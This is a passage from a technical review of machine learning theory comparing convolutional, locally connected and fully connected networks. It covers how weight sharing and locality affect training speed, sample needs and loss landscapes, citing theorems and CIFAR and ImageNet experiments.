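A run of 3,000 steps is also too short to distinguish slow learning from no learning. In the table above, separate filters with five patches need 53 units of time, which is 5,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 with an exact gradient. With SGD, gradient noise easily hides a pull of 0.001, so the learning rate has to be much smaller.

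### Can a wide network do without sharing?

The closest test of a wide unshared network on this kind of target comes from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They trained a two-layer fully connected network with 300 hidden neurons, using a new example at every step. Each input was a list of 100 random signs, +1 or −1, and the label was

z₁ + z₁z₂…z₅ + z₁z₂…z₉ + z₁z₂…z₁₄

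where each z is now one of the inputs. The network had to discover which inputs mattered and how to combine them. It did learn, in stages with long plateaus between them. It picked up z₁ in roughly d steps and the product of five in about d³ steps, where d is the number of inputs. For d = 100, d³ is a million.

Abbe and colleagues explain these times by the *leap* of a target, which is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to discover at once if it learns the terms in the best order. For z₁ + z₁z₂…z₅ the leap is 4, because the network learns z₁ first and then has to discover the other four inputs together. They conjecture that a fully connected network of reasonable size needs about d^(leap − 1) steps of SGD, or about d steps if the leap is 1, apart from logarithmic factors and some exceptional targets. They proved a version for Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions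 such as training the two layers one after the other.

Without the easy term, the leap of the five-way product is 5 and the network needs about d⁴ steps. The easy term therefore reduces the number of steps for an unshared network by only a factor of d. The calculation with overlaps gives the same result, since learning the first filter removed one of the four weak overlaps.

The conjecture also covers Gaussian inputs, so it applies to the patch target. Five patches of 75 numbers make 375 inputs, and 375³ is about 53 million. A locally connected network only has to search within each patch, which suggests something nearer 75³, or about 420,000. Constant factors could change these figures a lot, but 3,000 steps is less than 1% of the smaller figure.

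The same theory shows when a network can learn without weight sharing. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ contains a product of four variables, but its leap is 1, and a wide two-layer network learns it in about d steps because each term makes the next one easier to learn. In the patch problem, adding a term z₁z₂ would give the second filter a pull of a₁, which is close to 1 as soon as the first filter is right. Separate filters fail on the target in the 2017 paper because it has no terms between frequency 1 and frequency k. Whether weight sharing is crucial for a real task therefore depends partly on whether the task has such intermediate steps.

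Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, proved that widening a fully connected network does not remove the extra training steps a jump requires. Their theorem holds for any width and depth, under a version of gradient descent that follows the population loss, limits the size of the gradients and adds random noise to every step. If the step size, the noise and the limit on the gradients stay fixed, the number of steps needed to learn a target such as z₁ + z₁z₂…z₅ on random signs must grow at least as fast as d⁴. The exponent is one higher than in the SGD experiment because the algorithm is different.

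The proof uses a symmetry of the training process. A fully connected network with random starting weights treats all its inputs alike, so if it can learn a target that depends on one set of inputs, it can learn the same function of any other set equally fast. With 100 inputs there are millions of such sets. The resulting functions are all uncorrelated, like the sparse parities that lazy networks fail to learn, so no single gradient direction carries much information about more than a few of them, and that little is lost in the noise.

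Abbe and Boix-Adserà's general theorem allows other symmetries, and one of them applies to locally connected networks with any number of filters per patch. If those filters start with independent Gaussian weights and the inputs are Gaussian, rotating the inputs within one patch makes no difference to training. The network therefore learns the target no faster when all patches use the same hidden filter u than when each patch has a different one, and the theorem again gives a lower bound on the order of d⁴ steps for five patches. Sharing filters across patches in the network breaks this symmetry, because rotating one patch but not the others creates a problem that a single filter can no longer solve.

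Width still helps an unshared network find a product, but not enough to change the power of d. Several groups have studied this on sparse parity, which is the hard term without the easy one. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), wider networks learned the product of 6 inputs out of 100 sooner than narrower ones. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with widths from 10 to 100,000, with 50 runs at each setting. More width always raised the success rate or left it unchanged.

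*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that SGD can learn a parity of k inputs. In its construction, a neuron starts well placed if its weights on the k relevant inputs all have the same sign and its bias has one particular value. These conditions have probabilities 2^(1−k) and 1/(2k), so for k = 6 one neuron in 384 starts well placed. A width of order k·2ᵏ·log k is enough for the network to contain all the neurons it needs, however many irrelevant inputs there are. A wider network is therefore more likely to start with the neurons it needs, but the number of training steps still depends on how many inputs it has to search through. Weight sharing shortens this search, because the filter learned from the easy term is used on every patch.

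### A single shared filter with ReLU outputs

In the product target, the easy term does most of the work. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, showed that gradient descent also finds a shared filter when the target is simply an average over patches. Their network applies a filter w to k patches that do not overlap, passes each result through a ReLU and averages:

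f(x) = (1/k)([w·x₁]₊ + … + [w·xₖ]₊)

A teacher of the same form with a filter w* produces the labels. With Gaussian inputs, the population loss is

(1/k) · E([w·x₁]₊ − [w*·x₁]₊)² + (1 − 1/k) · (‖w‖ − ‖w*‖)²/(2π)

The first part compares the two filters on a single patch. The second part comes from pairs of different patches. Because these patches are independent, the second part depends only on each filter's average output, which depends only on the filter's length.

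If there are at least two patches, the gradient is zero at only two points, the solution w = w* and a saddle at −w* multiplied by (k² − k)/(k² + (π − 1)k). The origin is a local maximum, with a kink. A filter pointing in the opposite direction to w* is active on exactly the patches where the teacher's filter is not, so changing its length can only bring the average output closer to the right value. With five patches, the best length for this is 0.56 times that of w*.

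Gradient descent almost never ends up at the saddle. The step at each point is a combination of w and w*, and the coefficient of w* is proportional to

(1/k)(1 − θ/π)

where θ is the angle between the two filters. This is never negative, so every step turns the filter towards w*, unless it starts exactly opposite. The factor 1 − θ/π is twice the share of inputs on which both filters are active. A random filter in many dimensions starts at about 90 degrees, where the factor is one half. The pull therefore does not shrink as the patches get larger, and it falls only in proportion to 1/k as their number grows. In the product target, by comparison, separate filters had a pull that fell exponentially with k.

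Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent from a random start reaches a loss of order ε in order 1/ε² steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability δ accounts for starts that point almost directly away from the solution.

The guarantee depends heavily on the Gaussian inputs. Sharing weights doesn't make every problem with one filter easy, since they proved that training this network on arbitrary inputs is NP-complete, by a reduction from a version of the set-splitting puzzle in the first section. To test the difference, they turned a puzzle with 40 elements and 760 subsets into 800 training examples, and then used the solution's filter to label 800 Gaussian examples. AdaGrad, a standard optimiser, recovered the true filter from the Gaussian examples. On the puzzle examples, it stopped at a loss of about 0.06, compared with about 0.1 for a network with all weights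 at zero.

When patches overlap, gradient descent can fail even if the inputs are Gaussian. Brutzkus and Globerson studied a filter with two weights that moves along the input one position at a time, with a true filter proportional to (−1, 1). If the first weight starts positive and the second negative, as in a quarter of random starts, gradient descent with a small learning rate never leaves that quadrant. The lowest-loss filter there points in the opposite direction to the true filter and has a smaller norm. With four positions, its loss is about 28% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

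However, restarting helps. In simulations with more than 1,200 true filters of various sizes and overlaps, a random start reached the global minimum at least one time in 17. At that rate, 50 restarts have about a 95% chance of success. Mori and Weber list later extensions of the convergence proof. Du, Lee and co-authors (2018) proved that gradient descent can recover a convolutional teacher in polynomial time even when the loss has bad minima. Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018) covered overlapping patches and a wider class of inputs with an algorithm similar to gradient descent.

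### When sharing is only a matter of speed

Brutzkus and Globerson did not compare their network with one that has separate filters, but their formula can be used to do so. With separate filters, the pull towards the true filter is (1/k²)(1 − θ/π) on each filter, which is k times weaker than on a shared filter at the same angle. Each filter's pull comes from its own patch and does not depend on the other filters improving first. Because an average has no high-frequency term, separate filters should still learn, but k times more slowly.

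Mori and Weber found the same factor. Their teacher applies a filter at P positions and adds up the results after an S-shaped activation, and the students see a new example at every step. If the positions are independent and each has many features, the locally connected student follows the same path as the convolutional one but takes exactly P times as many steps. Each example contributes to a shared filter's gradient from all P positions, but to a separate filter's gradient from only one. The result holds even at large learning rates, where SGD noise matters, and simulations with 1,000 features per position agreed with the theory. When the positions are correlated, as neighbouring patches of a photograph are, the exact factor no longer holds and the advantage of sharing can shrink.

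How much weight sharing helps training therefore depends on the target. If the target adds the filter's outputs across positions, sharing saves a factor equal to the number of positions. If the target multiplies those outputs together and also contains an easy term, the saving grows exponentially with the number of positions in the product.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares deep convolutional networks, locally connected networks and Transformers on sequences generated by a hierarchy of hidden variables. The test loss dropped in stages as the networks learned more of the hierarchy. The locally connected network learned the first two stages about as quickly as the convolutional one, but needed noticeably more training for the third and more still for the fourth. From the third stage on, its loss curve nearly matched the Transformer's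 after the number of training steps was rescaled by a constant factor. The paper concludes that weight sharing is the main reason convolutional networks did better at the later stages. It tests only one family of artificial languages, though, and sharing doesn't help with every target. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that a locally connected network does as well as a convolutional one when the labels depend on a short pattern of neighbouring inputs.

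## How much of the benefit comes from sharing weights and how much from local connections?

A convolutional network (CNN) combines local connections with shared weights. A locally connected network (LCN) has only the local connections, and a fully connected network (FCN) has neither. Comparing an LCN with an FCN therefore isolates the effect of local connections, and comparing an LCN with a CNN isolates the effect of weight sharing.

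Weight sharing and local connections could each reduce the number of gradient steps or training examples that a network needs. If training uses a new example at every step, as in much of the theory, the two numbers are the same. With a fixed set of images they differ, because training can continue without new images. In that case, if a gap in test performance between two networks closes with longer training, the slower one only needed more steps, but if the gap remains after both fit the training data, the worse one needs more examples.

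### A short pattern among many inputs

The strongest theoretical case for locality comes from the *k-pattern problem*, which Malach and Shalev-Shwartz introduced in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*. Each input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label depends only on k neighbouring values. The network has to learn where those values are and how they determine the label.

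A wide CNN can solve this problem almost without changing its filters. With k = 5, for example, the pattern can take 32 forms. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz start each filter weight at +1/5 or −1/5 at random and set the bias to −4/5. The weighted sum of five inputs is 1 if they all match the filter's signs and at most 3/5 otherwise, so after the bias and the activation the filter outputs 1/5 for one form and zero for the other 31. By their formula, about 2,070 filters are enough to detect all 32 forms with 99% probability. The output weights at the right position then only need to learn the label for each form, which is a linear problem. When k is at most of order log n, gradient descent on both layers reaches any given error in a number of steps polynomial in n. They prove this for a very over-parameterised network, with a sufficient width of order n³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

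This argument does not depend on the positions sharing their filters. An LCN has different random filters at each position, which detect the 32 forms just as reliably. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that weight sharing "gives no benefit" on this problem.

An FCN fails because its random starting weights treat all inputs alike, as explained in the previous section, so it gains nothing from the k signs being neighbours. For 1,000 inputs, a target that is the product of ten neighbouring signs, and a million hidden neurons, the bound puts the average squared length of the hidden weights' initial gradient below 10⁻¹⁴. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz infer that gradient descent stays stuck there. Lahoti and colleagues object that this is not a lower bound on what an FCN needs, because a tiny gradient stops training only if the computer's arithmetic is too imprecise to follow it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's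 theorem in the previous section partly answers this objection, because it assumes noise at every step and a bounded number of steps.

Locality helps here because the architecture encodes which inputs are neighbours. If the inputs were shuffled into an unknown order, neither locality nor a search for a better architecture would help. The search would have to find k relevant inputs among n, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that when k is of order log n.

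Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also ran an experiment in which each input was a row of handwritten digits and the label was the parity of the middle three. CNNs and LCNs did well on rows of every length, while the FCN was no better than chance on rows of 19 digits. The LCN clearly beat the CNN, a result they leave unexplained. A likely reason is that only the middle of the row matters, so the other positions just add noise to the gradient of a shared filter. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the FCN did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did badly on long ones.

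### Local connections on photographs

Neyshabur (2020) measured both effects on photographs in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*. He built a deep CNN with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, each followed by two fully connected layers. He then removed the weight sharing from each to get an LCN, and added all the missing connections to get an FCN. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 400 and 4,000 passes through the training images.

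| Network | Deep, 400 | Deep, 4,000 | Shallow, 400 | Shallow, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.84% | 89.79% | 84.14% | 87.05% |
| Locally connected | 86.13% | 86.07% | 81.52% | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | 64.78% | 63.62% | 72.77% | 78.63% |

After the longer training, the deep network loses 3.7 points when weight sharing is removed and another 22.5 when locality is removed as well. The shallow network loses 1.2 and then 7.2 points. For both networks, removing locality causes about six times the loss that removing sharing does. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the LCNs did as well as the CNNs or slightly better, and the FCNs were still behind.

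The FCNs cannot have done badly for lack of weights, because the deep FCN has 256 million and the deep LCN has 3.4 million. Training the deep FCN ten times as long did not help either, so its problem was not simply slow training. The shallow networks kept improving with longer training, and the gap between the shallow CNN and LCN shrank from 2.6 points to 1.2. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, it shrank from 2.8 points to 0.5. Much of the advantage of sharing weights in shallow networks was therefore faster training, but for deep networks the gap grew with longer training on both data sets.

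An FCN can also acquire local connections during training. Neyshabur trained FCNs with a method that keeps shrinking the weights and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The networks reached 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the shallow LCN, and most of each neuron's surviving connections came from a small neighbourhood of the image. This is consistent with the hardness of the k-pattern problem, because neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, so the data contain information about which inputs belong together, while independent random signs do not.

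### Weight sharing on photographs

Two other groups compared CNNs and LCNs directly, because neurons in the brain cannot share weights and both groups wanted to know how much this reduces accuracy. In *Learning in the Machine*, Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) used networks with three convolutional layers. Without shifting the images, both networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, and accuracy on held-out images was 67.1% for the CNN and 64.7% for the LCN. Weight sharing was therefore unnecessary for optimisation in this case, and the remaining gap is in generalisation.

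They also trained on randomly shifted images, expecting that an LCN would learn similar filters at every position if the same objects appeared everywhere. Its filters did become more alike, but on CIFAR-10 the shifts helped the CNN more than the LCN. The best CNN reached 77.4% and the best LCN 73.2%, so the abstract's claim that such networks match CNNs does not hold there.

The gap is much larger with deeper networks and harder tasks. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Mehta and colleagues (2021) trained a 20-layer residual network on small images and a half-width ResNet-18 on ImageNet, each with and without weight sharing. They also tried a compromise in which they periodically paused training and replaced the filters in each group of positions with their average. Between pauses the filters drift apart. With 3 × 3 filters, every third position in each direction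 belongs to the same group, so each channel has nine different filters after averaging.

| Data set | CNN | LCN | LCN, averaged every 100 batches | LCN, averaged every batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.2% | 49.8% | 52.8% | 58.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 38.6% | 29.6% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| ImageNet | 63.5% | 46.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% |

Removing weight sharing lowers accuracy by between 7.4 points (CIFAR-10) and 16.8 points (ImageNet), although the ImageNet figures come from one run each. Averaging the weights across locations after every batch recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. Averaging once every 100 batches still recovers almost half of it on ImageNet.

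Pogodin and colleagues found that longer training did not close the gap between locally connected networks (LCNs) and convolutional networks. LCNs trained four to eight times longer with a much smaller learning rate barely matched LCNs with normal training. Including 16 differently shifted copies of each image in a batch raised the LCNs' CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80.9% to 85.0%. This suggests that the LCNs needed more examples of each feature at each position rather than more training time.

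### Why separate filters need more examples

Lahoti and colleagues proved that this can happen, using a simple model of an image with P patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed signal vector of length 1, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Gaussian noise with variance σ² covers the whole image. The signal's position doesn't affect the label, just as a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph without changing the label.

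The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the factor σ², which is the same for all three networks.

| Network | Examples needed | With P = 10, d = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | P + d are enough | 85 |
| LCN | at least Pd; P(P + d) are enough | 750 to 850 |
| FCN | at least P²d | 7,500 |

Each filter in an LCN learns the signal only from images that have it in that filter's patch, which is about one image in P. Each filter needs about d such images, so the LCN needs about Pd in total. A CNN uses every image to train the same filter. The extra P in its bound comes from the analysis of gradient descent, and Lahoti and colleagues expected d alone. In an FCN, the signal at each position is an unknown direction in the space of all Pd inputs rather than in one patch of d, so the network needs about Pd images for each position, or P²d in total.

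These numbers grow exactly as the weight counts did in the first section's table of layers. Training speed does not contribute to the difference, because the upper bounds for CNNs and LCNs use only two gradient steps.

The lower bound for FCNs covers gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights and any other method that works equally well when the inputs are rotated. It does not cover Neyshabur's method, which favours weights that are exactly zero, because a rotation turns zeros into other numbers. His FCNs could therefore learn local connections without contradicting the bound.

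Weight sharing saves a factor of P in this model, where the signal moves, but does nothing in the k-pattern problem, where the informative inputs stay in one place. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* shows that the saving can grow with depth in a hierarchical task. Cagnetta and colleagues generated sequences of 16 symbols from a four-level tree. A hidden symbol at the top produces two hidden symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on, with the same random rules at every position within a level. The network predicts the last symbol from the others.

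To use distant symbols efficiently, a network has to work out which hidden symbol produced each pair. It can do so because pairs with the same hidden origin predict the last symbol in the same way. This evidence weakens with every link of the tree between the pair and the last symbol. With v symbols at each level and m rules for each symbol, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that inferring the hidden structure up to level ℓ takes more than

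v·m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − m/v) examples, if the network learns each position separately

v·m^(ℓ+2)/(1 − m/v) examples, if it reuses at every position what it learned at one

In the second case, a network that has learned to decode the nearest pair can decode all pairs at once. It can then relate the last symbol to hidden symbols, which are closer to it in the tree than the visible ones and so predict it better. For v = 16 and m = 4 the estimates are:

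| Hidden levels to infer | Separate positions | Reuse across positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The two estimates agree at the first level, which covers the first two drops in the loss. This fits the experiment in the previous section, where the LCN fell behind the CNN only from the third drop. Each training step used new sequences, so the LCN's delay means it needed more examples as well as more steps.

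### One shared filter against P separate ones

Mori and Weber give the most exact comparison of CNNs and LCNs. They found that a CNN learns P times as fast when the P positions are independent, in the limit where the number D of features at each position is very large. The previous section explained why the pull towards the teacher is P times as strong on a shared filter. The same factor also holds at large learning rates, where random fluctuations matter, because the noise grows by the same factor. Each SGD step moves a filter along the input vectors of the current example, so besides the pull it adds a random displacement, whose squared length determines how much noise enters the filter. The CNN's displacement is a sum of P vectors, one for each position. With many features, independent input vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared length of the sum is the sum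 of the P squared lengths. In this limit the pull and the noise are both exactly P times as large, so one CNN step has the same effect as P LCN steps at any learning rate.

Mori and Weber also varied the size of the CNN's filter. If the filter spans as many positions as the teacher's, the CNN needs a number of examples proportional to D. If the filter is larger, the number is proportional to D log D. These results come from numerically solving the equations of training for values of D up to 10¹², not from a proof.

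The extra logarithm arises because training has to break a tie between two solutions. Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three, so the student can place a copy of the teacher's filter on the left, in the middle or on the right. Training first reaches a plateau where the student overlaps equally with the left and right solutions. Only the small asymmetry of the random starting weights, of order 1/√D, breaks the tie. This asymmetry grows exponentially, so the time to leave the plateau is proportional to log D. It takes about twice as long with 10¹² features as with a million. An oversized filter does little harm here compared with the k-pattern problem, because the activation gives every part of the filter a useful gradient from the start.

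### Correlated positions and noisy labels

To model the correlations in photographs, Mori and Weber give every pair of positions the same correlation c, and they add noise with standard deviation σ to the labels. With a constant learning rate η, this noise keeps disturbing the weights, and the error settles at a floor above zero. For small η the floors are

LCN: (ησ²/π) · P/√(1 + 2T)

CNN: (ησ²/π) · [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)]

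where T is the average square of the teacher's weights. With P = 6, c = 0.5 and T = 1, the LCN's floor is 1.10ησ² and the CNN's is 3.57ησ², about 3.2 times as high.

The difference arises when the network sums its outputs. At a single position, the error in the filter's weighted sum is equally large in both networks. In the LCN, the errors at different positions are independent and tend to cancel. In the CNN, the same imperfect filter acts on similar inputs, so the errors are correlated and accumulate. The sum of six independent errors with variance 1 has a variance of 6. If each pair has correlation 0.5, the variance is 6 + 30 × 0.5 = 21, which is 3.5 times as large. The network's S-shaped activation reduces this ratio to 3.2.

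The LCN's error floor does not depend on c and grows in proportion to P, while the CNN's grows with the square of P. At the same learning rate, the LCN therefore ends with a lower error whenever the positions are correlated. It can also learn faster. In a run with four positions, c = 0.5 and no label noise, the LCN's error fell sooner than the CNN's.

But an equal learning rate is not a fair comparison, because the overlap between filter and teacher grows P times faster in the CNN at the start of training. With six positions, the CNN can learn the signal as quickly as the LCN with a sixth of the learning rate, which also reduces its floor to a sixth. The table gives the CNN's floor divided by the LCN's, for P = 6 and T = 1.

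| Correlation c | Equal learning rates | CNN's learning rate one sixth of the LCN's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.89 |

By the same formulas, a CNN with a learning rate P times smaller has the lower floor for every correlation below 1. This agrees with what Mori and Weber found when they tuned each network's learning rate for a given length of training. When the positions were correlated, the best rate was always lower for the CNN than for the LCN. The LCN had the lower error after short training, but the CNN had the lower error after long training.

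For four positions, T = 1, σ = 1 and filters that cover one position, the CNN is predicted to overtake the LCN after roughly 4c examples per feature. With c = 0.5 and 1,000 features, that is about 2,000 examples.

The LCN's early lead comes mostly from its lower starting error. Its random filters produce unrelated outputs that partly cancel, while the CNN's single random filter produces similar outputs at all positions. With these settings and c = 0.5, the starting error is 4.6 for the LCN and 6.5 for the CNN. A network that always output zero would have an error of 3.3, so both students begin by unlearning their random outputs. Smaller starting weights would reduce the LCN's early lead.

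These results concern students with a single filter and no spare width, and they assume that distant positions are as strongly correlated as neighbouring ones. The unlimited supply of new examples also matters. On a fixed set of images, Pogodin and colleagues found no advantage for LCNs, even though pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

### Sharing in infinitely wide networks

If a network has very many channels, sharing can lose its effect. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, studied Bayesian training, which averages over all the networks that random initialisation could produce, counting more heavily those that fit the training labels, instead of running gradient descent. As the number of channels grows without limit, the outputs of a random network become a *Gaussian process*, meaning that its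 outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel, which gives the covariance of the outputs for each pair of inputs, then determines every prediction.

Novak and colleagues proved that CNNs and LCNs have the same kernel, and hence make the same predictions, unless the network uses *pooling*, which here means averaging each channel over all positions before the output layer. A network with one hidden layer and n channels shows why. Without pooling, its output is

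f(x) = (1/√(nP)) · Σⱼ Σₚ aⱼₚ[wⱼ·xₚ]₊

where the output weight aⱼₚ is different for each channel j and position p. The kernel for two images x and x′ is the average of f(x)·f(x′) over random weights. A term that combines position p of one image with a different position q of the other contains the product aⱼₚaⱼ_q of two independent output weights, which averages to zero. Only terms that compare the images at the same position survive. Whether position q uses the same filter as position p therefore makes no difference.

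With pooling, each channel has one output weight for all positions, and the mixed terms between positions remain. Suppose two images contain the same two orthogonal unit-length patches in opposite order. Without pooling, the kernel between the two images is 32% of the kernel between one image and itself. With pooling and shared filters it is 100%, so the network treats the images as identical. An LCN gains nothing comparable from pooling, because its filters respond independently at each position.

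This may partly explain why the experiments on photographs disagree about the value of sharing. Sharing added only a few points in Neyshabur's networks, which have no pooling over the whole image. It added far more in the residual networks of Pogodin and colleagues, a type that normally ends with such pooling. The networks also differ in depth and training, so pooling is probably only part of the reason. Mori and Weber's student networks add up their outputs over all positions, which is also a form of pooling.

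Despite this result, weight sharing may still help wide networks without pooling. In the experiments of Novak and colleagues, trained LCNs and FCNs performed about as well as their infinitely wide Bayesian counterparts. CNNs trained by SGD could do much better than their infinitely wide counterparts, especially with ReLU activations and a large learning rate. They conjecture that sharing helps SGD in a way that is absent from the Bayesian limit, but they did not separate the effect of SGD from that of finite width. The best trained CNN with pooling had a test error of 14.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 22.57% for the only infinitely wide network with pooling that they evaluated.

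The section on networks larger than their data set describes two infinite-width limits for training with SGD. In one, lazy training, the filters hardly move. For the one-layer network above, the mixed terms cancel from the kernel that governs training, as in the Bayesian case, so sharing changes neither the speed nor the outcome of training. In the other, the mean-field limit, the output is divided by the width and the filters do move. Cagnetta and colleagues used this scaling in their CNNs and found that results stopped changing beyond about 512 channels, yet the CNNs still learned the deeper levels sooner than the LCNs. This suggests that, without pooling, extra width removes the advantage of sharing only if it also stops the filters from learning.

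## When does weight sharing make training harder?

A layer with shared weights can use only some of the weight settings available to an untied layer of the same size. For the sizes in the first section's table, convolutional layers with one filter form a 75-dimensional subspace of the 7,500-dimensional space of fully connected layers, and gradient descent on the shared weights cannot leave it. If the loss decreases only in directions that leave the subspace, training stops, although an untied network at the same point would be at a saddle and could continue to improve.

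Brutzkus and Globerson's earlier example with overlapping patches shows that training can get stuck in a network with a shared filter, but not whether untying the weights would let it escape. The clearest evidence that untying can help comes from *equivariant networks*, whose weights are tied so that a change to the input, such as a rotation, changes the output in a matching way. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, because when the image moves, the pattern of filter outputs moves with it. Other equivariant networks handle rotations of molecules or reorderings of a list.

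### A layer with two free numbers

Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, studied a layer whose hidden neurons must change places whenever its inputs do. With three inputs and three hidden neurons, this rule leaves only two free numbers among the nine weights. The diagonal weight a connects each input to the neuron with the same number, and the off-diagonal weight b makes all the other connections. A network that adds up the neurons' outputs then computes

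f(x) = [ax₁ + bx₂ + bx₃]₊ + [bx₁ + ax₂ + bx₃]₊ + [bx₁ + bx₂ + ax₃]₊

Xie and Smidt's networks have a few more inputs and neurons, but this smaller version has the same trap, and we can calculate its loss exactly for Gaussian inputs. Suppose the teacher has a = 1 and b = 0, so it computes [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊ + [x₃]₊. On the line a = b, the student's three neurons are identical. Identical neurons receive identical gradients and stay identical, so gradient flow cannot cross the line from one half of the slice to the other.

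| Part of the slice | Best a | Best b | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a = b | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| a < b | −0.32 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

A network that always predicted the average label would have an error of 1.02. A student that starts with a < b can do much better, but it cannot reach the teacher. If a and b are drawn independently from the same distribution, half of all starts have a < b.

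Plain gradient descent on a and b can cross the line a = b. The layer has three diagonal weights and six off-diagonal ones, so where the neurons coincide, b receives twice the gradient of a and moves twice as fast. Xie and Smidt accordingly found a curved boundary between the starting points that succeeded and those that failed. Rescaling can move this boundary but never removes it. When they rescaled the diagonal weight to equalise the two speeds, the boundary became the straight line a = b.

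They repeated the experiment with other random teachers and usually found two minima. In most cases where they could not see two, the teacher's diagonal and off-diagonal weights were almost equal, which puts the minima very close together. For two teachers, a different and more prominent boundary appeared. They could not explain it, but suspect additional bad minima like those Safran and Shamir found in untied networks. Extra minima also tended to appear with an S-shaped activation, so they are not specific to ReLU.

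### Releasing the tie

An untied student has six exact solutions to this problem, one for each way of assigning its three neurons to the teacher's. Only one of them fits the tied pattern, but the untied student can reach one of the other five from the bad minimum. The table follows a route that starts very close to the bad minimum, along which all three neurons' weight vectors turn together. Neurons 2 and 3 have the same three weights as neuron 1, shifted by one and two places respectively.

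| Weights of neuron 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | 0.049 |
| (−0.24, 0.33, 0.91) | 0.028 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The tie forces the two weights of 0.67 to stay equal. Without it, one grows to 1, the other shrinks to 0, and the loss falls to its global minimum. The bad minimum of the tied network is therefore a saddle of the untied one, much as a spare neuron can turn a bad minimum into a saddle. This agrees with Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which untied students with fewer than six neurons never seemed to get stuck.

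Xie and Smidt observed the same thing in training. They let a tied student settle in the bad minimum, then removed the constraint and continued training. The curvature there was negative in at least one direction, and the loss fell to zero. The network broke the symmetry along the way but ended up exactly equivariant again, with weights that were a permutation of the teacher's. In this solution the hidden neurons still change places when the inputs do, but according to a different rule. Each such rule has its own slice of the space of untied weights, and the bad half of one slice can lie close to the good half of another.

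### When the theorem applies

Xie and Smidt also proved that a tied network has at least two minima under certain conditions. The settings where neurons coincide must have exactly one dimension fewer than the slice, so that they divide it in two, as a line divides a plane. The loss must have a minimum away from this dividing set, and at some fixed distance from the origin it must rise outwards in every direction. At every point with zero gradient, the loss must also have non-zero curvature in every direction.

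The theorem does not establish that the extra minimum is bad. Xie and Smidt tested networks that represent signals on a sphere as combinations of wave patterns. The two minima were mirror images of each other and equally good for patterns of odd degree, but they differed for patterns of even degree.

The condition on dimensions is restrictive. If each of the three inputs is a pair of numbers instead of a single number, the layer has two diagonal and two off-diagonal weights, and its neurons coincide only if each diagonal weight equals its off-diagonal counterpart. These settings form a plane in the four-dimensional weight space, and training can go round it. In a convolutional layer with small filters, neurons at different positions see different inputs, so they coincide only if the filter is zero. The theorem therefore does not predict a wall for an ordinary filter with several weights.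 Traps may still exist, since Xie and Smidt often saw several minima in spherical networks that do not meet the condition.

They also note that the argument treats the tied network as part of a larger, untied one, and it is not obvious what the larger network should be for equivariant networks that multiply features together, as many models of molecules do. They don't know in general when releasing the constraint turns a bad minimum into a saddle, and their experiments show only that it sometimes does.

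### Loosening the constraint during training

Engineers had tried releasing the constraint before this theory existed. Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, replaced each tied layer fₑ by

f(x) = fₑ(x) + θWx

where W is an unconstrained matrix. The number θ rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of training and falls back to 0 in the second half. Two penalties keep Wx small and W close to equivariant. The finished network has no extra term, so it is exactly equivariant and no larger than before. When they held θ constant instead, accuracy dropped sharply once they removed the term.

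Releasing tied weights in this way is a form of over-parameterisation, because the extra matrices add weights that the target does not require. These matrices disappear after training. VN-PointNet, a rotation-equivariant network that classifies three-dimensional shapes from a set of points, has about 9 million weights during training instead of 2 million.

Three later methods change how the constraint loosens and tightens:

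- Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, criticised the 2024 method as sensitive to its schedule. Their method, ACE, starts with the extra terms at full strength. A penalty on each term grows for as long as the term remains positive, and so pushes it towards zero.
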